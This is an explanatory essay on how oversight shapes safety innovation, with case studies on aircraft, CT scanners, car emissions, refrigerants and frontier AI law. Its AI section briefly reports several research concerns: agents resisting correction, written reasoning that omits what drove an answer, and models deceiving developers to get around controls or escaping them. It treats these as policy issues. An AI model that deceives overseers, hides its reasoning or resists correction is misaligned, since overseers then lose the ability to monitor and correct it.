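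Accident figures don't yet show how much these changes helped. The fatal accident rate in American private and other non-airline flying fell from somewhat more than 1.1 per 100,000 flight hours in the early 2010s to around 1 by the end of the decade, but training, weather information and navigation also changed. The totals don't separate airplanes with the new indicators from those without them, and pilots who choose to buy safety equipment may be more careful anyway. The 2017 standards apply mainly to new designs, which replace old airplanes very slowly. The aircraft-certification part of the 2025 rule took effect only in July 2026.

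### When the cost falls on what is new

In the example based on Galasso and Luo's model, an approval cost that applied only to new designs stopped work on the safer one. Reviewing old designs as well can reverse that result. Suppose a new alerting system would save a manufacturer $100 million in accident costs, but would cost $60 million to develop and $50 million to get approved. The manufacturer would lose $10 million by installing it. If keeping the old system also required a $50 million review, the manufacturer would be $40 million better off with the new one.

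This works only if the manufacturer can't avoid the review by selling the old design unchanged, which would still save it $10 million. A deadline for upgrading existing airplanes, like the one in 2029, removes that option.

Regulators have a good reason to look harder at new designs, though, because years of service expose many faults that may still be hidden in a new system. The Boeing 787's lithium batteries were new to airliners, and after two of them caught fire in January 2013, regulators grounded the fleet for three and a half months. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

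New safety equipment can also fail to produce the expected improvement in safety. In 2010 the NTSB compared small airplanes with electronic cockpit displays to similar ones with traditional dials. Those with the new displays had fewer accidents overall but a higher rate of fatal ones. Their pilots tended to make longer trips and fly more in bad weather, so the displays may not have caused the higher fatal rate.

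MCAS was new too, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification process had not adequately considered new uses of design features. Closer attention to what was new would have helped. But Boeing expected such attention to lead to more certification work and pilot training, so it had a reason to make MCAS look familiar. An FAA engineer who believed MCAS was a small addition to the speed trim system had less reason to ask what would happen if MCAS's only sensor failed.

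## Medical scanners, car exhaust and refrigerants: what patent records show

The investigations of the 737 MAX uncovered minutes and presentations that show why Boeing made particular choices. Researchers seldom see such records, so many studies of how oversight affects invention rely on patents. Patents are public, dated and describe what each invention does, so a researcher can count the safer or cleaner ones separately. Berthélemy didn't do this for nuclear reactors, so his study could measure only the rate of invention. Studies of medical scanners, cars and refrigerants come closer to measuring whether inventions became safer or cleaner.

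### Measuring direction with patents

A researcher picks out the patents that serve a safety purpose and compares them with patents in a similar field, before and after an accident or a new rule:

    effect = change in safety patents − change in comparison patents

If safety patents rise from 10 to 18 a year while patents in the comparison group rise from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is six extra safety patents a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the event being studied. Nobody can check that directly, but it is easier to believe if the two groups moved together beforehand.

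The comparison field should be similar to the one being studied, but not so similar that the event affects it too. If a company moves engineers from image quality to radiation safety, safety patents rise and image-quality patents fall, so the formula counts the same move twice. A more distant field avoids this, but then a rise in safety patents might only mean that the whole industry was inventing more.

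Sorting patents by purpose also takes care. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that a catalyst for a power station can fall into the same official category as one for a car. They therefore also searched patent summaries for keywords and read the results to remove irrelevant ones. Researchers usually date a patent by when the inventor applied for it.

Patent counts miss inventions that companies keep secret or don't bother to patent. A trivial patent also counts as much as a breakthrough unless the researcher corrects for value. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) does this by counting only inventions with patent applications in Europe, Japan and the United States, since few people would pay for all three to protect a worthless idea. Even a valuable patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention.

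### CT scanners after the radiation overdoses

A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into detailed images of slices of the body. A chest scan delivers about 350 times the radiation of an ordinary chest X-ray. In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings the year before and had not noticed the mistake. Over the next two years the New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation errors.

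*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines how inventors responded. It uses US patents on X-ray and CT equipment filed from 2005 to 2015, which fall into 140 narrow categories. Eight of these cover radiation safety, such as shielding and exposure control. The other 132 cover other features of the same machines and served as the comparison group.

From 2010 on, the average safety category had 1.78 more patents a year than the 1.63 it would have had if it had kept pace with the others. That is an increase of about 110%, or roughly 85 extra patents across eight categories over six years.

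The size of the increase depends on the comparison group. It was between 56% and 87% when Galasso and Luo used MRI and ultrasound machines or medical implants for comparison instead. It fell to 36% in their strictest test, which excluded every company that patented both radiation equipment and implants. Every estimate shows an increase, but given the smaller ones, "more than doubled" may be too strong.

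New products changed too. Manufacturers have to notify the FDA before selling a scanner, and after 2010 they submitted about 30% more notifications for radiation imaging devices than expected from the trend in other devices. Most of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose.

Some of the new features were simple, such as a dose display and an alarm if the dose was too high. The more ambitious change was iterative reconstruction, a different way of turning X-ray data into pictures. It starts with a guess at the image and repeatedly corrects it against the data. With the usual method, a lower dose meant a worse image, but iterative reconstruction can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. It was still slower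 on modern computers, and the pictures looked so artificially smooth that radiologists needed about three months to get used to them.

GE and Siemens, the two largest manufacturers, already included iterative reconstruction in products in 2010. They must have been working on it before the scandal, so the overdoses probably sped up its development and sale rather than starting the research.

### A shift toward safety without a new rule

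In *Risk-mitigating technologies*, a short VoxEU account of the study, Galasso and Luo write that invention increased "even without changes in liability or regulation". Congress considered a bill to require certification for scanner operators but never passed it. The FDA found that GE and Toshiba, which made the scanners involved, had broken no rules. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, the courts also cleared the manufacturers, because the hospitals had set the machines up wrongly.

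The FDA investigated for a year and sent the manufacturers' trade association a list of suggested improvements. The House of Representatives held a hearing, and the FDA began taking longer to approve radiation devices. The trade association then wrote standards for dose alarms and similar features, one of them explicitly in response to the FDA's suggestions. This pressure probably helped spread these simpler features, but the FDA had not asked for anything as ambitious as iterative reconstruction.

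Galasso and Luo think customers were the main cause. After 2010, high-radiation scans for Medicare patients fell by about 20% relative to other imaging, so demand for scans was weakening. Yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, compared with a chest X-ray machine. Some advertised their low doses to patients. Hospitals also wanted to avoid lawsuits over future errors, so liability law may have contributed even though it hadn't changed.

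This makes it harder to credit oversight in other cases. A serious accident often leads to public alarm and new rules at about the same time. If Congress had passed its bill in 2010, researchers comparing patents before and after might have credited the law with doubling safety invention, even though most of the increase would have happened anyway. The same problem arises with nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

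Customers can push manufacturers toward safety only if they know about a danger and have reason to avoid it. Patients had read about the overdoses and knew the radiation would enter their own bodies. A driver breathes very little of his own car's exhaust, and the owner of a leaking refrigerator suffers almost none of the resulting damage to the ozone layer. Rules were therefore more likely to have been needed for exhaust and refrigerants.

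### Lawsuits against doctors and suppliers

Liability can also influence invention when it falls on the people who use a technology. Several US states have capped the damages patients can win for pain and suffering in malpractice suits. In a study of the years 1985 to 2005, Galasso and Luo found that such a cap was associated with 15% fewer medical-device patents in the state. Their explanation is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits spend less on monitors, diagnostic tools and other equipment that helps them avoid mistakes.

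Two details support this. The drop was largest in the fields of medicine where patients were most likely to sue, and the caps didn't seem to affect the highest-quality patents, which a general loss of funding might also have reduced. But the study didn't count safety devices separately, so the 15% figure measures a change in the rate of invention, and the change in direction is inferred from where the drop occurred.

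Liability had the opposite effect on implants. In the late 1980s patients began to have serious problems with jaw implants made by a company called Vitek, which went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had received only a few thousand dollars for the plastic in those implants. DuPont won them all, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers did the same. In one industry survey, about 60% of plastics suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Brookings estimates that implant patents fell about 35% below the level they would have reached if they had kept pace with patents for other medical devices. The number of new implants submitted to the FDA also fell sharply.

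Here liability discouraged innovation rather than redirecting it toward safer designs. In Galasso and Luo's formula, a firm abandons a risky design because it can compare that design's expected liability with a safer one's. DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and couldn't cheaply find out which implants were dangerous, so it stopped supplying the safe ones too. The patent study excluded the kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits, so the decline it measured was in products nobody had sued over. Some of the lost inventions might have harmed people, but the suppliers didn't separate those from the rest when they withdrew.

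In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability as long as they take no part in designing, making, testing or selling the implant. This leaves the liability with the company that chooses the design and can make it safer. But small implant makers may go bankrupt, as Vitek did, and leave injured patients with nobody to pay them.

### Catalytic converters and airbags

The 1970 Clean Air Act is a standard example of technology forcing. It required carmakers to cut unburned fuel and carbon monoxide in exhaust by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. The industry fought the law, and Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, said it could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

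Carmakers first tried to meet the limits by adjusting their engines. Lee and colleagues write that the standards, especially the one for nitrogen oxides, were so strict that carmakers had to give this up. In 1975 carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. From 1980 a more advanced version also broke down nitrogen oxides, and electronic sensors kept the mixture of air and fuel right.

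The industry won years of delay, so the full limits took effect only in 1980 and 1981, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later estimated that a 90% reduction added $746 to the cost of a car. But the law got carmakers to install catalytic converters, which few customers would have bought voluntarily. Because the gasoline engine stayed in place, the converter is, in Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, a safety technology added to a risky product rather than a substitute for it.

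These companies faced a second technology-forcing rule at the same time. In 1970 the federal highway safety agency ordered them to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, without relying on people to fasten a seat belt. The agency had airbags in mind. General Motors tested them in 1,000 Chevrolets and offered them as an option from 1974 to 1976, but sold only about 10,000. The agency let Ford install a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Airbags became common only after Chrysler made them standard in its American cars in 1988.

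Airbags took about 15 years longer than catalytic converters. To explain the delay, Lee and colleagues cite a 2002 study by David Gerard and Lester Lave, who stress enforcement. The highway safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, but the EPA needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from resisting the airbag rule. Other researchers think airbags returned because customers had become more willing to pay for safety. Both explanations could be true, since the government had also reinstated its automatic-protection rule in 1984.

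Lee and colleagues looked for the effects of both sets of rules in patents from 1968 to 1998. They found 2,108 patents on exhaust control and 6,357 on safety. Both rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s, and the increases roughly match the periods when the government was tightening its standards. Safety patents rose in the 1970s even though hardly anyone was buying airbags, which shows that patenting can increase well before use does.

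The researchers used the cost of the required equipment as a measure of how strict the rules were. Higher costs were followed by more safety patents the next year, particularly for airbags, but not by more exhaust patents, which is odd because exhaust control is the success story. They attribute this to the 1980s, when equipment costs stayed high but no new exhaust standards were coming, so firms had little reason to invent. They point instead to the years of unusually high patenting, which fit the tightening of the Clean Air Act. But oil prices and foreign competition also differed in those years. The history of the converter is better evidence that the law caused the change than the patent counts are.

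### Standards, fuel taxes and electric cars

Rozendaal and Vollebergh studied a later set of rules, which limit the average carbon dioxide emissions or fuel consumption of the cars a company sells. They used patents from 2000 to 2016, of which 16,627 were for clean technologies (electric, hydrogen and hybrid cars) and 19,392 were for combustion engines. Governments usually announce these standards years in advance, so the researchers measured strictness by how fast the average carmaker had to improve:

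    strictness = (current emissions − target) ÷ years until the target applies

In 2009, for example, the European Union set a target of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer for 2015. New cars averaged 145.7 grams when the target was set, so carmakers had to cut about 2.6 grams a year. Strictness counts as zero if the target is voluntary or the average carmaker already meets it. The researchers estimated each inventor's exposure to these rules, and to fuel taxes, from the countries where that inventor had previously applied for patents.

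The table shows their estimates. An estimate of 0.19 means that patents rise by about 0.19% when either strictness plus one (added to avoid zeros) or the fuel tax rises by 1%. Estimates in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

| Type of invention | Standards | Fuel tax |
|---|---|---|
| All clean technologies | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Electric cars | 0.30 | (0.20) |
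| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 0.22 | (0.15) |
| Hybrid cars | (0.13) | (−0.38) |
| More efficient combustion engines | (0.12) | (−0.01) |
| Other combustion-engine technology | (0.05) | (−0.25) |

The standards had their clearest effect on electric and hydrogen cars, the inventions that differ most from the existing engine. The estimated overall effect of fuel taxes is larger, but it varies a good deal with the statistical method, while the estimate for standards is fairly stable.

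The effects are moderate. Rozendaal and Vollebergh estimate that standards produced 2,041 of the 16,146 clean patents from 2001 to 2016, or about one in eight. They also estimate that clean patents would have increased by almost 20% if every country in the study had decided in 2017 to allow only zero-emission new cars from 2035. But that figure relies on a percentage rule meant for small changes, and the calculation involves a doubling of strictness. Their full formula gives about 14.5%.

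The standards also didn't reduce patents on combustion engines. Clean technology gained a larger share of all patents because inventors added clean inventions without dropping others. Carmakers could have met every standard announced in those years with combustion engines alone, so they had a reason to keep improving them while they explored clean technology.

Better batteries might have encouraged both inventors and regulators, which would make the standards look more effective than they were. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think this unlikely, because electric cars were rare and expensive when the strictest rules came in around 2010, and California had repeatedly weakened its own electric-car targets after carmakers missed them. The patent data also end in 2016, before most of the growth in electric cars, from about 17,000 worldwide in 2010 to more than 40 million in 2023.

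### Designing cars to pass the test

Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running cars through a fixed cycle of speeds that engineers knew in advance. In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had written software for its diesel cars that recognized this test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

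Oversight prompted the software, but its purpose was to pass the test, which makes it an extreme case of circumventive innovation. It could not have been detected from patent counts, because a patent on an exhaust filter counts as clean even if the car's software switches the filter off. The FAA's limits on engine failures were harder to cheat because the agency counted shutdowns on ordinary flights.

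Carmakers can also exploit a badly chosen measure legally. Rozendaal and Vollebergh cite research showing that Japanese companies made some cars heavier because heavier cars had easier fuel-economy targets. Companies can meet a carbon dioxide standard by selling more diesels, which use less fuel than gasoline cars. Diesels rose from about 30% to 50% of new cars in the European Union over the period of the study. But diesels tend to emit more nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, so a rule on one pollutant can increase another.

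### Finding substitutes for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production and use by 1998. They also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so a company could not easily avoid the limits by moving abroad.

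The chlorine in CFCs damages the ozone layer. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in the common refrigerant CFC-12 with hydrogen produces HCFC-22, which is less harmful. Replacing both produces HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Chemists had known about these molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how to make many of them cheaply, whether they were toxic, and how to redesign equipment to use them.

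Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with those for 28 industrial chemicals that had similar earlier trends and no connection to ozone. Before the agreement, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Articles increased by more than 500%.

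Many patents mention several of the substitutes, so this method counts them more than once. Dugoua also counted each patent only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other chemicals. This gave an increase of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. These lower figures are probably the better measure of how much invention increased.

Some people argue, with some justification, that industry accepted the agreement because it already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after governments signed the agreement.

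Dugoua found, though, that the monthly figures rose gradually over several years, with no sudden jump. If companies had been hiding finished technologies, they would have rushed to patent them once the agreement made them valuable. Companies had begun research on substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely and they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. They returned to the same molecules when regulation became likely again. This pattern fits the idea that only a rule could make the substitutes profitable, since nobody would pay several times more for one while CFCs were legal.

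Public alarm is another possible cause, as it was with CT scanners. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 and firmly linked it to CFCs in March 1988, just as patents were starting to rise. But Dugoua found that patents also rose sharply for most of the six substitutes used only in industry, where consumers would hardly notice the change. This makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out public pressure on governments.

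The first targets were modest. Companies could make large cuts by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully, and spray cans already had cheap alternatives. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning. Dugoua argues that research after 1987 lowered the expected cost of replacing them in these uses, which helped governments agree in 1990 and 1992 to a complete phase-out. Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

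### From the ozone layer to the climate

The new refrigerants, HFCs, are a clear case of risk substitution. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol did not limit HFCs, because it covered only substances that damage ozone.

HFC-134a also warms the climate, but much less than CFC-12, which warms it more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a therefore helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But the world kept buying more air conditioners and refrigerators, and the Montreal Protocol gave manufacturers no reason to prefer refrigerants that warmed the climate less. Scientists had known since the 1970s that CFCs trap heat, so negotiators could have considered warming when they judged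 the replacements.

Governments closed this gap in October 2016 by amending the Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. Before the deal, they faced much the same uncertainty as in 1987. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate-policy group, they were asking whether enough companies could supply alternatives at a reasonable price, and whether a few firms' patents would keep poorer countries from using them. A patent can encourage a company to develop a safer product but also make that product too expensive for others to adopt.

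Choosing a replacement still involves other hazards. Companies first sold CFCs in 1928 to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants. Two of the alternatives that warm the climate least are ammonia, which is toxic, and propane, which is flammable. Engineers can make propane safe enough for a kitchen refrigerator by using a small amount in a sealed system, but a large air conditioner needs much more, which makes a leak more dangerous.

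## Frontier AI: what rules have changed in the systems being built

Refrigerant makers knew which part of a CFC molecule damaged the ozone layer, so they could look for chemicals without it. AI researchers still disagree about which features of a system make it dangerous. They have proposed several kinds of system as safer, but the main laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) barely distinguish among them. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks and publish how they manage them.

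### Four design choices

An AI assistant answers a request and waits for the next one, while an agent pursues a goal over many steps, for example by writing and running software, with little human approval. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks agents are more dangerous because a system with goals may resist correction. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting in the world. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that such tools would lose out to agents, because agents are more useful and can learn faster by choosing what to try. Some people conclude that full autonomy is inevitable. A programmer can also turn an assistant into a simple agent by connecting it to other software.

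Many AI models reason through a problem before they answer, either in text that people can read or in internal states, which are long lists of numbers. In a 2025 paper, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and several dozen co-authors argued that readable reasoning gives developers a chance to notice harmful plans before a model acts on them, and asked developers to consider this when choosing a design. But reasoning in internal states may be more efficient. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that it did better than text on some logic problems, with fewer steps. Readable reasoning may also be incomplete. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints that changed its answers, its written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

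A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A company that keeps them private can block a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave these reasons in 2023 for caution in releasing the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that open models, whose weights are published, should be safer because many outsiders can examine them and no single company controls them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found the same year that most studies of misuse had not measured how much open models add to what people can already do with other tools.

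A narrow system does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued in 2019 that a collection of specialized services could provide the benefits of very advanced AI without relying on a single system that pursues its own goals. The main objection is that one general model can replace many specialized ones, and often does better because what it learns about one subject helps with another. Narrow systems aren't always safer, either, since the biological design tools that worry DNA-screening experts are narrow.

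Nobody has measured the expected harm of these designs the way the FAA measured engine shutdowns. How much each design choice matters also depends on the others. Publishing the weights of a weak, narrow model may do little harm, and readable reasoning matters more in an agent that can act before anyone checks its answer. A legislature that wanted to favor the safer design would have to take sides in arguments researchers haven't settled.

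### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the widest scope. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, share information with authorities and with companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Meta refused, objecting that the code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro).

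California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and release a report with each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model helping with weapons, committing crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

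New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's law. Its framework requirements come directly from that law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

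| Law | Duties apply from | Who checks the developer's work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Outside evaluation is optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

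The California law holds a developer to a framework that the developer writes itself. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty, but it can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Brookings describes the law as requiring disclosure rather than restricting what models can do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Another argument for keeping the law neutral between designs is that rules written around today's AI models could hinder alternatives. The NRC wrote its rules around light-water reactors, which made other designs harder to license.

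The EU has stronger enforcement powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. In principle, it could use these powers to make a company change a design. For now, its AI Office plans to use them only where technical discussions with developers aren't enough.

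A few provisions do treat designs differently. SB 53 applies only to models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks, so specialized systems are exempt. This gives narrow AI a small advantage, but the amounts at stake are tiny. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that its main duties cover. SB 53's exemption also doesn't depend on risk, so it would cover a dangerous biological design tool as well as a harmless one.

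In Europe, free, open-source models are exempt from certain duties unless they pose systemic risks, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*. Under SB 53, developers must explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, so a company that publishes its weights has less to explain there, but it must still assess catastrophic risks.

California's incident rules could discourage developers from keeping their models' reasoning readable. A developer must report when its model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. A company that can read its model's reasoning is more likely to discover such deception and have to report it. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm similarly gains nothing by investigating its own product. No developer is known to have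 hidden a model's reasoning to avoid having to report deception.

The clearest ban on a type of AI system took effect in the EU on December 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, it prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. The ban applies to systems based on what they produce and doesn't govern whether developers build agents or publish weights.

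### Stricter requirements that legislators dropped

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did include a design requirement that developers be able to shut down a model and its copies completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains this requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved away from liability and toward transparency after the veto, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

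New York's law also became weaker. According to MultiState, the 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and those that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

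Congress may replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override them for three years and have federally licensed organizations audit large developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would go further, giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government stop unsafe models. That would come closer to prior approval than anything in the state laws. Neither draft has become law.

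### What developers changed, and why

The best-known recent decision to withhold a model was Anthropic's. In April 2026 it restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. SB 53 was already in force but didn't require this. The White House began to consider mandatory review only afterward, and in June it settled on a voluntary program. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a federal center test models before release. These tests may delay or change some models, but CSIS gives no example.

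The government did force one withdrawal. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Mythos and another new model, Fable. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models for everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The withdrawal was clearly a result of the order, but the order covered who could use the models. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, which people anywhere could download.

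Lawsuits and public pressure have changed some consumer products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. In October Character.AI, which faced similar lawsuits, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, citing news reports and questions from regulators. Liability probably contributed to both decisions, but so did bad publicity, much as it did with CT scanners. The changes restricted who could use the chatbots and how, but the underlying models stayed general and conversational.

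The new laws deserve only part of the credit for safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law may have made the documents more consistent and harder to abandon, but a count of frameworks after January 2026 would mostly reflect a practice that existed before it.

None of these cases shows a binding rule moving a developer from a riskier design to a safer one. Readable reasoning, for example, arose because language models work in text, and no law requires it. Rules could have led to changes that outsiders can't see. The European Commission says its discussions with companies are meant to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't name a model that changed as a result. Better evidence would be internal records like Boeing's, or figures showing that developers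 covered by a law shifted research money toward a safer design while similar developers elsewhere did not.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A company often adapts another company's general model for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. A rule on one of these companies can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game in which the general developer moves first. It brings the base model to a safety level s₀. The application firm then raises safety to s₁, or drops the product, in which case neither company earns anything. Their profits are:

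    developer         = δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²
    application firm  = (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

Here, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level for the base model, the finished product or both.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. The formulas then give these results.

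| Minimum safety level | Base model | Finished product | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the product | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the base model, 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer has a good reason to invest in safety. If it invested nothing, the application firm would raise safety only to 0.25, and the developer's revenue would fall by half. Under a required minimum of 0.40, the application firm must reach 0.40 by itself. The developer therefore stops its safety work, which saves it 0.0625 and reduces its revenue by only 0.05. The finished product is 20% less safe than it would have been without the rule.

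A "weak" rule in this model is one set at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway. In the example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies to the product alone makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and their costs follow these formulas. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also ran 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect.

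Rules on both companies can do much better. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both companies earn more. They couldn't reach this result by agreement alone, because once the developer had done its part, the application firm would profit by doing less than it had promised. The rules bind both companies, so each knows the other has to contribute. A strict rule on the application firm alone makes the product equally safe in this example, but it eliminates that firm's profit, so any further cost would make the firm drop the product.

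The model makes strong assumptions: customers pay more for a safer product, regulators can measure safety and always enforce the minimum, and a unit of safety is worth the same whichever company adds it. The last assumption is doubtful for AI. A medical software firm can add human review and test its product on clinical cases, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. Two products could meet the same minimum and still expose patients to different dangers. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

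The main AI laws don't closely match the harmful case. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate model developers. The EU imposes duties on both developers and the companies that build on their models, though it has postponed its rules for high-risk applications until at least December 2027. The warning applies more directly to a hospital or banking regulator that sets a low standard for AI products and leaves regulation of the base model to others.

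### Paying for safety

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewards as well as rules. Arbel, a law professor, thinks Congress is more likely to accept them, and that they could produce the knowledge needed for good mandates later. The proposal has several parts:

- Developers would get tax credits for safety research.
- Customers would get a credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate.
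- Companies that lead on safety would get priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances.
- A presidential medal and a public leaderboard would reward safety advances with prestige.

The tax credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had money, but that act's credit changed where they spent it. AI companies also have plenty of money. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%.

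The most serious objection to subsidizing safety research is that officials may not be able to tell it from research that only makes models more capable. Work that helps a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Scores on many safety tests also rise with general ability, so a company can improve them just by building a stronger model. Arbel would use audits to separate the two kinds of research, and doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies when they already have strong reasons to invest in capability.

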